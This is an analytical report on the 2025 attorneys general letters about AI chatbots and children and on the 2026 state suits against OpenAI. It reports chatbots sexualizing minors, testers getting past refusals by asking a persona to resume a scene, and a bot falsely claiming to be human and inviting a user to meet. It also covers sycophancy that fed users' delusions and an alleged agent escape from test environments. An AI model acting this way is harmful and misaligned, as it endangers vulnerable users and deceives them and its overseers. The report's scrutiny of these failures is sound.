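# The August 2025 letter from 44 state attorneys general on AI chatbots and children

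## The letter and the Reuters report that prompted it

On 25 August 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and two US territories sent a joint letter to the makers of the best-known AI chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. In it, they warned that they would use all their legal authority to protect children from harmful chatbots. A story published eleven days earlier by the news agency Reuters prompted the letter. It reported that internal rules at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

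Much of the dispute is about companion chatbots, which have a persona and are built for ongoing social, emotional or romantic conversation. Start-ups such as Replika specialize in them. Meta put them inside messaging apps that teenagers already used, alongside a general assistant called Meta AI, which could also take on a persona.

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory, who can investigate companies and sue them under that state's laws. Voters elect most of them. They send joint letters through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a nonpartisan body with no enforcement power of its own. A multistate letter is therefore not legally binding, and its influence depends on what each signatory might do afterwards in their own jurisdiction.

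An attorney general's most likely step is to sue under the state's consumer-protection law. These laws vary in wording, but most follow the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and many state courts borrow the federal tests. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. Telling parents that a chatbot suits all ages could be deceptive if it will engage in sexual role-play with a 13-year-old. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unfairness requires no false statement, so a company could describe a harmful product accurately and still break the law. Some states apply an older, looser test, which asks whether the practice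 offends public policy or is unethical or oppressive.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz on 14 August 2025. Both are reprinted in full by the Pulitzer Prizes, which honored Horwitz and a colleague in 2026 for their reporting on Meta. The first story was about a document of more than 200 pages entitled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. The standards set the limits of what a bot could produce and, according to the text, did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" replies.

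The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They could also describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness. In one example, the bot tells a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of the child is "a masterpiece". The sample replies for romantic role-play with a minor included one in which the bot leads the user to a bed.

The document also prohibited bots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Gizmodo's *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids* reports that bots also could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, and that the user in the role-play example was a high-school student. Meta's minimum age is 13, and in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Markey remarked that it was odd to have rules for children whom Meta says it keeps off its platforms. The document included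 an example with an eight-year-old, so Meta apparently expected some children under 13 to use them anyway.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and told Reuters that the company had removed them. Meta did so only after Horwitz began asking questions earlier that month. Stone conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The company declined to share the revised text.

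The word "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with that list of approving departments. Reviewers of a 200-page document may have missed a few examples, and Horwitz's stories do not establish who read which page. Hawley (2025), chairman of a Senate subcommittee, pursued this point the next day in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanding every draft of the standards and the names of those who had decided to change them.

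Reuters later reported on a related decision in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). According to internal documents filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* noted that he wrote none of the disclosed messages. The account of his views therefore comes from subordinates. In IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*, Stone dismissed the state's version as inaccurate and selective. The filing is about who could use the companions and does not establish how the passages on children got into the standards.

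Horwitz's second story was about an adult, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. On Facebook Messenger he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the model Kendall Jenner. The bot said it had feelings for him, proposed a meeting, insisted it was real when he asked, and gave him a New York address with a door code. On 25 March 2025 he hurried out after dark to catch a train, fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

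The exchange was about a thousand words long. It began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the bot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, and the blue check mark that Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic appeared next to its picture. Horwitz found no rule in the standards against bots claiming to be people or suggesting real-life meetings. Meta declined to comment on the death and did not change its rules on romantic role-play with adults.

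Robert Mahari of Stanford University, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), feared that policymakers would focus on age limits and neglect vulnerable adults. The August letter gives that fear some support, since it does not mention Wongbandue. The attorneys general addressed chatbots that pass themselves off as human in another letter that December.

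### The earlier warning to Meta

The attorneys general already had evidence about Meta's chatbots from an earlier report. *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) appeared in The Wall Street Journal in April and was also by Horwitz, who then worked there. The newspaper had held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's bots over several months, using accounts with different ages. When the testing began in January, Meta AI engaged in sexual scenarios even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Using the licensed voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, it did the same with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Some user-created personas posed as minors and played out sexual scenes with adults.

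The bots often refused at first or tried to change the subject, but the testers could regularly get past a refusal by asking the persona to return to the previous scene. In one chat the Cena voice narrated its own arrest for statutory rape. This shows that the model could produce text connecting the conduct with the crime, and that doing so did not stop it from continuing. The Journal, and later the attorneys general, took the exchange as a sign that the bot was aware of the illegality, which reads too much into it.

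Meta called the tests manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports Meta's estimate that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days. This figure does not contradict the tests, because such tests look for what a system will do under pressure and cannot show how often it happens in ordinary use. A share of responses also does not show how many children received them, and a count by registered age would miss minors who had signed up as adults. For a product with close to a billion monthly users, even a very small share could mean a great many conversations.

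Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025) confirmed that Meta changed its chatbots anyway. Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play through Meta AI and sharply restricted explicit audio in the celebrity voices. In tests shortly before publication, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta AI still often went along with such scenes when users said they were underage.

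On 27 May 2025 the attorney general's offices of 28 states, all held by Republicans, wrote to Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer. The letter was on the letterhead of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), Alan Wilson, and nearly all of its facts came from the Journal. It ended with six questions. The first four asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether any such role-play was still available, whether it was available to users under 18, and whether it involved personas that posed as minors. The last two asked whether Meta intended to end it for under-18s and for the childlike personas. The signatories asked for answers by 10 June.

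In a statement the next day, *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025), Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti advised every other company with a chatbot to "take heed". He also attacked a proposal then before Congress to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years.

No reply from Meta has become public, though the company may well have sent one privately. In August the attorneys general referred to their May letter but did not mention a response. Some of the answers had already been published, because Meta had told the Journal about the new limits on minors' accounts, but the rule on romantic conversations with children had not. If Meta removed that rule only in August, as the company told Reuters, it was presumably still in force on 10 June.

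### What the attorneys general wrote in August

The August letter had more signatories and more recipients than the May letter to Meta. Of the 28 states in the May group, 24 signed again; Alabama, Kansas, Montana and Texas did not. Texas was pursuing the matter on its own. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reported that the state's attorney general had opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI on 18 August. New signatories included the Democratic attorneys general of California and New York, and the territories of American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Two Republicans, Skrmetti of Tennessee and Wilson of South Carolina, led the effort with two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina.

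The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the letter on the signatories' behalf to 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Google, Luka Inc., Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. Luka makes Replika, so the list covers 12 companies. The signatories made specific allegations about only Meta, Google and Character.AI, and used them to warn the other nine companies.

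The letter opens with a promise to use "every facet of our authority" against "predatory artificial intelligence products". The attorneys general wrote that they wanted the companies to succeed, but not at the expense of children. Discussing the Meta document, they said they were "uniformly revolted" and that the chatbots' conduct appeared to violate their states' criminal laws. To show that Meta's case was not isolated, they cited their May letter and two lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers, one about a suicide and the other about a suggestion that a boy kill his parents.

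The attorneys general then argued that companies are best placed to prevent harm because they have real-time data on how users interact with their products, and that because they profit from children's use, they owe children a legal obligation "as consumers". That phrase is the nearest the letter comes to consumer-protection law. The letter's broadest legal claim follows, that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". The signatories offered no argument for this claim, which is so general that it leaves open who would be liable for a chatbot's words and whether a crime that depends on a person's intent can be committed through software.

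The letter makes its more emotional argument by comparing AI with social media. The attorneys general wrote that large technology companies had pushed a new product on everyone, including children, and ignored known dangers while engagement figures rose. They admitted that regulators shared the blame because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough". They expected the potential harms of AI to dwarf those of social media, and they did not intend to be slow again. They said the companies should see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator" and err on the side of safety. The letter closes: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

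The word "knowingly" makes the letter's threat narrower than it had to be, because in many states an attorney general can win a court order against a deceptive practice without proving that the company knew it was deceptive. But the word fits the Meta document. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), Skrmetti distinguished an algorithm that goes astray, which engineers can fix, from executives who adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". A written rule backed by named departments is the kind of evidence that would prove a company knew.

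The letter is strongly worded but contains no specific demand, deadline or statutory citation. The May letter had included questions and a date. In its press release, the National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged that the August text "does not propose specific enforcement actions" and presented it as notice that the coalition was watching. According to Tennessee's press release, the signatories demanded that company policies include guardrails against sexualizing children. That demand can be inferred from the letter but is not stated in it. For guidance on how to comply, companies had only "Don't hurt kids", which the attorneys general called "an easy bright line". That line is easy to apply to a policy like Meta's, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that a lonely 16-year-old talks to every night.

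### The quotation and the eight-year-old

In the letter's central factual sentence, the attorneys general cited Meta's internal documents and wrote that the company had approved chatbots that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The quoted words come from Horwitz's summary of the passages Meta had told him it was removing, though the quotation marks suggest they are Meta's own. The document's wording, as Reuters quoted it, was "romantic or sensual" conversations with "a child".

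The eight-year-old appears in the standards' example about praising a child's body, whereas the user in the role-play example was in high school. The attorneys general combined the two, describing an approval of romantic role-play with eight-year-olds that no published passage contains. Some of their offices went further. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) says Meta approved "sexualized roleplay" with children as young as eight, and Tennessee's release uses the same expression, although the standards prohibited descriptions of sexual acts in role-play with a child. Ten days before the letter, Hawley had correctly linked the age to the example about praising a child's body.

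The slip matters little in a press release, but it would matter more in a lawsuit, because Meta's lawyers could answer a claim about eight-year-olds and role-play by producing the document. The difference between "romantic" and "sexualized" also matters for the suggestion that the chatbots broke criminal laws, since offenses of this kind commonly depend on sexual content.

The correction helps Meta less than it might seem to. The general permission referred to "a child", and the wording Reuters published gave no minimum age, so the attorneys general's reading is a possible inference, though not a quotation. The passage about an eight-year-old, in which a bot admires the body of a shirtless child, is hardly more defensible than the one they described. Meta did not dispute the document's authenticity or the substance of Horwitz's summary, and Stone agreed that the company should never have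 allowed such conversations.

The document records only what Meta was prepared to accept from its chatbots, so it is not evidence of how they behaved with actual children. The Journal's tests show how the chatbots behaved, but with reporters who posed as teenagers. When the attorneys general signed their letter, they had good evidence that the policy was bad and that the product would follow it, but they had no count of the children it had reached.

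## The attorneys general's case: existing law already covers chatbots

The attorneys general contend that states need not wait for new legislation, because the duties that bind any seller of consumer products already bind the makers of chatbots. In August 2025 they asserted, without argument, that a machine's involvement does not excuse unlawful conduct. They argued the point in a longer letter that December, and by October 2026 nine states had taken the argument to court in suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. "No law has an AI exemption," as EPIC, a privacy group that supports one of those suits, puts it in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

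The attorneys general of California and Delaware could review OpenAI's plan to restructure, because a nonprofit controlled the company, which has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware. On 5 September 2025 Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a Californian teenager and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and said that whatever safeguards were in place had not worked. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, after accepting conditions on safety. Most other attorneys general had no restructuring to review, so they had to rely on general law.

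### The letter of December 2025

The December letter went to 13 addressees at 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Character Technologies. It was signed by 42 attorneys general (2025), from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) gives the same count and lists the leaders as Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which have Republican attorneys general, and New Jersey and Massachusetts, which then had Democratic ones. California and Tennessee signed the August letter but not this one.

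This time the attorneys general wrote about adults as well as children. They listed six deaths, including those of two boys, aged 14 and 16, who died by suicide. The four adults were Thongbue Wongbandue, whom the August letter had left out; a 35-year-old Florida man who died in an encounter with police; and an 83-year-old Connecticut woman and her 56-year-old son, who killed her and himself. The attorneys general also listed domestic violence, poisonings, hospitalizations for psychosis and "other delusional spirals". Most of the footnotes cite news stories, and the one for "incidents of poisoning" cites a single case report in a medical journal. The attorneys general wrote that reports had "implicated" chatbots in these events, which leaves open how much the chatbots contributed.

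The attorneys general sorted the faulty replies into two classes, sycophantic and delusional. A model is sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for instance by flattering users, validating their doubts or fueling their anger. A delusional output is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which includes any output in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Examples include a bot insisting that it was real and blushing, and a bot assuring a troubled user that crazy people don't ask whether they are crazy.

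The definition of "delusional" is much too broad. It covers any false output, such as a wrong date for a battle, and might even cover a polite "I'm happy to help". The attorneys general limited some of their demands to "dangerous" or "potentially harmful" outputs, but they also asked companies to publicize the changes they make to training whenever they detect any delusional output. Taken literally, that demand would apply to every factual error a company finds. A court would apply the legal test for deception, which is narrower than the letter's definition.

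The problem with the section on children is its evidence. The attorneys general described ten kinds of conversation that they said "parents have publicly reported". In one, a bot playing a 21-year-old tried to convince a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for a sexual encounter. In another, a bot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. Eight of the ten footnotes cite a report on Character.AI by ParentsTogether Action, a campaign group, and a ninth cites a news article about the same report.

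Those conversations came from a study by ParentsTogether Action and another campaign group, Heat Initiative, not from parents' reports. In 2025, adult researchers using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking with 50 bots and logged 669 harmful exchanges, about one every five minutes. Like The Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta's bots, the study shows how the product would respond to a child's account, but not how often real children received such replies. It also covers only one of the twelve companies that received the letter. The attorneys general added that many of their offices had received similar complaints. Those complaints could supply the missing evidence, but the letter gives neither their number nor their contents.

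The letter also appears to misstate a statistic. The attorneys general wrote that 72 percent of teenagers had interacted with an AI chatbot, and cited the ParentsTogether report. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI attributes the 72 percent figure to a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, and applies it to teenagers who had used AI for companionship at least once. If both figures come from that survey, as seems likely, the letter turned a finding about companionship into one about chatbots in general.

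### How training produces agreement

The technical part of the letter is its best. It attributes the fault to a choice the company made in training rather than to an unlucky reply in one conversation, and it is easier to hold a company responsible for a choice than for an accident.

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then show people several answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how much a rater would like any given answer, and they adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters often prefer true answers, but not always. If they lean even slightly toward answers that agree with them, the reward model picks up that preference and the chatbot learns to agree. For most users this results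 in a little flattery, but it also confirms the delusion of a man who thinks his mother is poisoning him.

To show that this happens, the attorneys general cited *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, one of the companies that received the letter. Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants shifted their answers toward users' stated views. In a large set of human ratings, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. They also found that a model showed some sycophancy before it was trained on human ratings, so the ratings are probably not the only cause.

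OpenAI described a real case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. A week earlier it had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made the chatbot so fawning that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Some testers had sensed that something was off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The attorneys general summarized this as giving RLHF "too much influence", which is slightly wrong, because the problem was which feedback counted rather than how much. They were right on the more important point that, by May 2025, a leading developer had publicly connected this behavior with risks to mental health and with emotional over-reliance.

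Later research gives some reason to doubt that users will protect themselves. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better. This matters for the unfairness test because users can hardly avoid a flaw when they see it as a sign of quality.

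The Florida Attorney General cites a study in which the psychiatrist Andrew Clark put a troubled teenager's proposals to several chatbots. The chatbots supported dating an older teacher 30 percent of the time and a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month 90 percent of the time. They were apparently less likely to support a proposal when the danger was obvious. Florida also cites a figure that ChatGPT tells users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but this is weaker evidence because "yes" is the right answer to most requests.

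The states disagree about whether sycophancy was intended. In December the attorneys general said the developer had not intended it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who signed the December letter, now calls it a purposeful feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to keep people talking. Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in several companies' models before 2025, which fits the December account better. Uthmeier's best support is the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the chat logs found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages. It also told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one. The case shows how sycophancy can bring in money, but it does not prove that anyone designed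 it for that purpose.

### The legal theory and the safeguards

The attorneys general named four duties that their states' laws impose: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to safeguard children's privacy online. A state must prove something different for each. A duty to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known. Under the test that Florida pleads, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. Some states have gone further and written laws for children's online services. Maryland, for example, requires companies to assess such a service's impact on children.

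The attorneys general also make a more ambitious argument from criminal law. In many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime, or to coerce someone into suicide, and they wrote that developers "may be held accountable" when a chatbot does so. They cited *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, by text and telephone, to kill himself. The case shows that words alone can make a person criminally responsible for a suicide. But the court could judge Carter's own state of mind, whereas prosecutors of an AI company would have to show that the people who built the system acted recklessly or intentionally. Florida may test the argument. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Uthmeier opened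 a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

The attorneys general also claimed that chatbots violate parents' rights by urging children to keep secrets. The Supreme Court decisions cited in their footnote protect parents from government interference, so they provide little support for a claim against a company.

The letter ends with 16 safeguards. The attorneys general asked the companies to confirm by 16 January 2026 that they would adopt them and to offer meeting times.

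| Kind of safeguard | What the attorneys general asked for |
|---|---|
| Testing and recall | Safety tests before release, with published results; public reporting on training data and known weak areas; recall of products whose dangerous outputs a company cannot stop |
| Warnings | A permanent warning on the screen where users type; direct notice to users who received harmful outputs |
| Outside audits | Independent audits and child-safety assessments open to regulators; freedom for academics and civil society groups to test models before release and publish what they find |
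| Incident reporting | A public log of incidents and fixes; response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs; statistics on complaints |
| Management and staff | Policies on sycophancy, delusional outputs and dark patterns, with training for the people who rate answers; named executives responsible for safety; performance measures that reward it; safety decisions kept apart from revenue; protection for staff who raise concerns |
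| Minors | No outputs that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents; conversations suited to the user's age; a published rule on when to alert parents, police or mental health professionals |

The 16 items go far beyond the August letter's "Don't hurt kids", and a company could act on most of them. But the attorneys general tied none of them to a particular statute. The on-screen warning follows from a duty to warn, and the child-safety assessments resemble what Maryland requires. No law they cited requires a company to keep revenue out of its safety decisions or to let outsiders publish test results without its approval. States usually get such terms by negotiating a settlement, for which they first need a credible lawsuit.

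### An assurance put to the test

The simplest basis for such a lawsuit is a claim of deception, and Meta is a good example. In May 2025 the Alabama Attorney General (2025), announcing the first letter to Meta, quoted the company's assurance to parents that "Meta AI is safe and appropriate for all ages". As far as the dates can be worked out from Meta's own account, its internal standards at the time permitted romantic or sensual conversations with a child.

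Florida's courts, for example, would ask whether that assurance was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The word "safe" might pass as vague praise that nobody takes literally. "Appropriate for all ages" is more specific, and a reasonable parent would read it much like a film rating. A parent who trusted it would not expect the company's own rules to allow a chatbot to flirt with their child. The detriment is that the parent, relying on the assurance, lets the child use the product or does not supervise its use.

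The state would not have to show that any particular child had such a conversation, because the test is about the statement and its likely effect. It also would not need the August letter's shaky claim about role-play with eight-year-olds. Meta could reply that the assurance described how the product normally behaved, and point to its estimate that sexual content was a tiny share of responses to minors. That reply is weak here because the standards treated the romantic conversations as acceptable behavior, though it would be a fair answer to a claim that the chatbot often misbehaved.

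### The suits against OpenAI

Uthmeier filed Florida's suit on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County, against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. As in the Meta example, he contrasts the company's statements, such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", with allegations that the free version had no age check and that parental controls worked only for families who chose to link their accounts. Four of the ten counts rest on the state's consumer-protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

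Uthmeier asks for damages, a permanent injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under Florida's statute, a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That is easier to prove than purposeful design, and the multistate letters may help prove it. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, joined the December letter, she said in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* that the coalition was "putting the A.I. giants on notice". A company that has received a description of a danger, with sources, will find it hard to argue that it could not have known.

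One count relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. Uthmeier argues that breaking this rule is an unfair practice under Florida law. The count is weakest on whether OpenAI acted knowingly. Uthmeier infers the company's knowledge largely from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT, and a court may want evidence that it knew particular users were children.

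OpenAI moved the case to federal court, Breckenridge reported in July in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge held that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, federal law takes over a field so thoroughly that even a state-law claim counts as federal. The ruling settles only which court will hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law displaces some of the claims.

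On 28 September Uthmeier returned to the Highlands County court with a much larger request. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Halting model development is a broad remedy for a misleading slogan about teenagers, and a court that accepts the deception claim could still decide that a corrected slogan and an age check would be enough. No ruling on the request has become public.

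Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had signed the December letter. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, recommends Arizona's five counts as a guide to the suits that rely entirely on consumer-protection law. Arizona accuses OpenAI of making false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store ratings. It also accuses the company of hiding dark patterns, such as sycophancy and a humanlike manner, that make users dependent. Finally, it alleges that the product is unfair because OpenAI released something addictive without adequate testing or age checks, and because the chatbot gives unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting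 advice.

Most of this comes from the December letter. The exception is a count alleging that OpenAI concealed incidents in which AI agents escaped from its test environments and hacked other systems. That complaint had its own multistate letter in August 2026, when Bird led 15 states in demanding answers about an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The count has little to do with children or conversation, and its presence in the suits suggests that the states are now gathering other complaints against OpenAI as well as pursuing a theory about chatbots.

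Other states used their own statutes. Arkansas added claims of negligence and defective design and a claim under its privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana relies on a rule that a company may not use a design feature to significantly prolong a minor's use of a service without consent, which fits the complaint about sycophancy more closely than any general ban on deception. Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older people. Zweifel-Keegan reports that across the eight suits, the states want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could stop advanced AI testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards in place. He thinks they filed separately to try the cases before local juries. Because the suits are separate, the courts may also reach different conclusions.

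Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, as is Uthmeier; the exception is Kris Mayes of Arizona. Attorneys general from both parties signed the August and December 2025 letters, but the Democrats who helped lead the December letter represented Massachusetts and New Jersey, which are not among the nine states suing OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan sees the suits as part of a trend of Republican attorneys general taking technology platforms to court, especially over children. The two parties' agreement on the warning has not yet extended to suing, though the partisan imbalance does not weaken the claims legally.

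No court has yet decided whether any of the nine states is right about the law. The product-defect claims in Florida and Arkansas look the most open to challenge. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI, in private suits over the Florida State University shooting, argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. Arizona's claims avoid that dispute because a consumer-protection law covers services as well as goods, and a false statement about either can violate it.

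## The companies' answer: better safeguards and one national rule

The companies never answered the attorneys general jointly, so this section takes their position from press statements, product announcements, court filings and lobbying in Washington. They say they are already making chatbots safer for teenagers, and in court they deny that the law makes them liable for what a chatbot writes. The largest companies want any new rules to be national.

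### Replies to the letters

Replika replied to the August letter within a day. In a statement printed in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, it called the conduct described in the letter "indefensible on any AI platform". Replika said it had designed its product only for adults and enforced this with an age gate at sign-up. Agreeing was easy for the company, since the attorneys general had made no specific allegation against it. Meta, which they had accused, did not immediately respond to 404 Media. The Daily Signal's *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer* reports that neither Meta nor Google answered its request for comment.

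OpenAI said it was reviewing the December letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, Friedman (2025) reports in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. The company added that it was still training ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world support. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate, work it called "neither simple nor political", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Microsoft and Google declined to comment, and Meta and Apple did not immediately respond, Rozen (2025) reports in *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general*.

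None of the 12 companies is known to have publicly committed to the 16 safeguards by the 16 January 2026 deadline. Some may have replied privately or accepted the offer of a meeting. Staying silent was also legally cautious, because a company that publicly promises to handle dangerous outputs within 24 hours and then takes a week gives an attorney general a new deception claim.

### What changed for minors

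The companies' better answer is the changes they made to their products, though it is hard to say what prompted them. Reuters published its stories on 14 August 2025, and the attorneys general wrote on 25 August. A day later the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children from companion chatbots. None of the companies credited the August letter when announcing the changes described here.

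Meta acted first, telling the news site TechCrunch on 29 August that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversation. The chatbots would refer teenagers to expert help instead. Meta also restricted teenagers to AI characters meant for education and creativity. It described these as interim steps, taken as it learned how young people used the tools.

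In October Meta announced controls that would let parents block some or all AI characters and see the topics their children discussed. Parents would not be able to switch off Meta AI, the general assistant. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters on all its apps until a new version was ready, because parents wanted more insight and control. The suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birth date and accounts that Meta's age-prediction software classified as a teenager's. It withdrew, at least temporarily, the access for minors that Zuckerberg had approved over his safety staff's warnings.

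Character.AI went furthest, announcing on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day in the meantime. They could still make videos and stories with its characters. To identify minors, the company combined its own age-estimation model with an outside verification service. In explaining the change, it cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters work perfectly. None of the three companies came closer to crediting the authorities, though Character.AI did not name the attorneys general. It also made a bigger concession than Meta, because it accepted that the danger might lie in the conversation itself and not only in the topics that filters block.

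On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. At the end of September it introduced parental controls that let a parent set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if a child seems to be in acute distress. Knutsson, in *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*, links the move to the FTC's inquiry and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The controls work only if both the parent and the teenager agree to link their accounts, a gap that Florida's attorney general later cited in a court filing.

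OpenAI responded to that gap by using software to estimate whether a user is likely to be under 18, based on signals such as the kinds of questions they ask. When the estimate is uncertain, the teenage settings apply, and adults can remove them by confirming their age, according to the technology site Nerdschalk.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI built these pieces into a separate version for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software classifies them as minors. The chatbot is meant to avoid romantic talk and anything that fosters emotional reliance on it, and never to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Reminders encourage users to take breaks. Parents with linked accounts can now also receive alerts about eating disorders. The chatbot is also meant to detect when a student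 is trying to shortcut an assignment and to offer guided steps instead of an answer.

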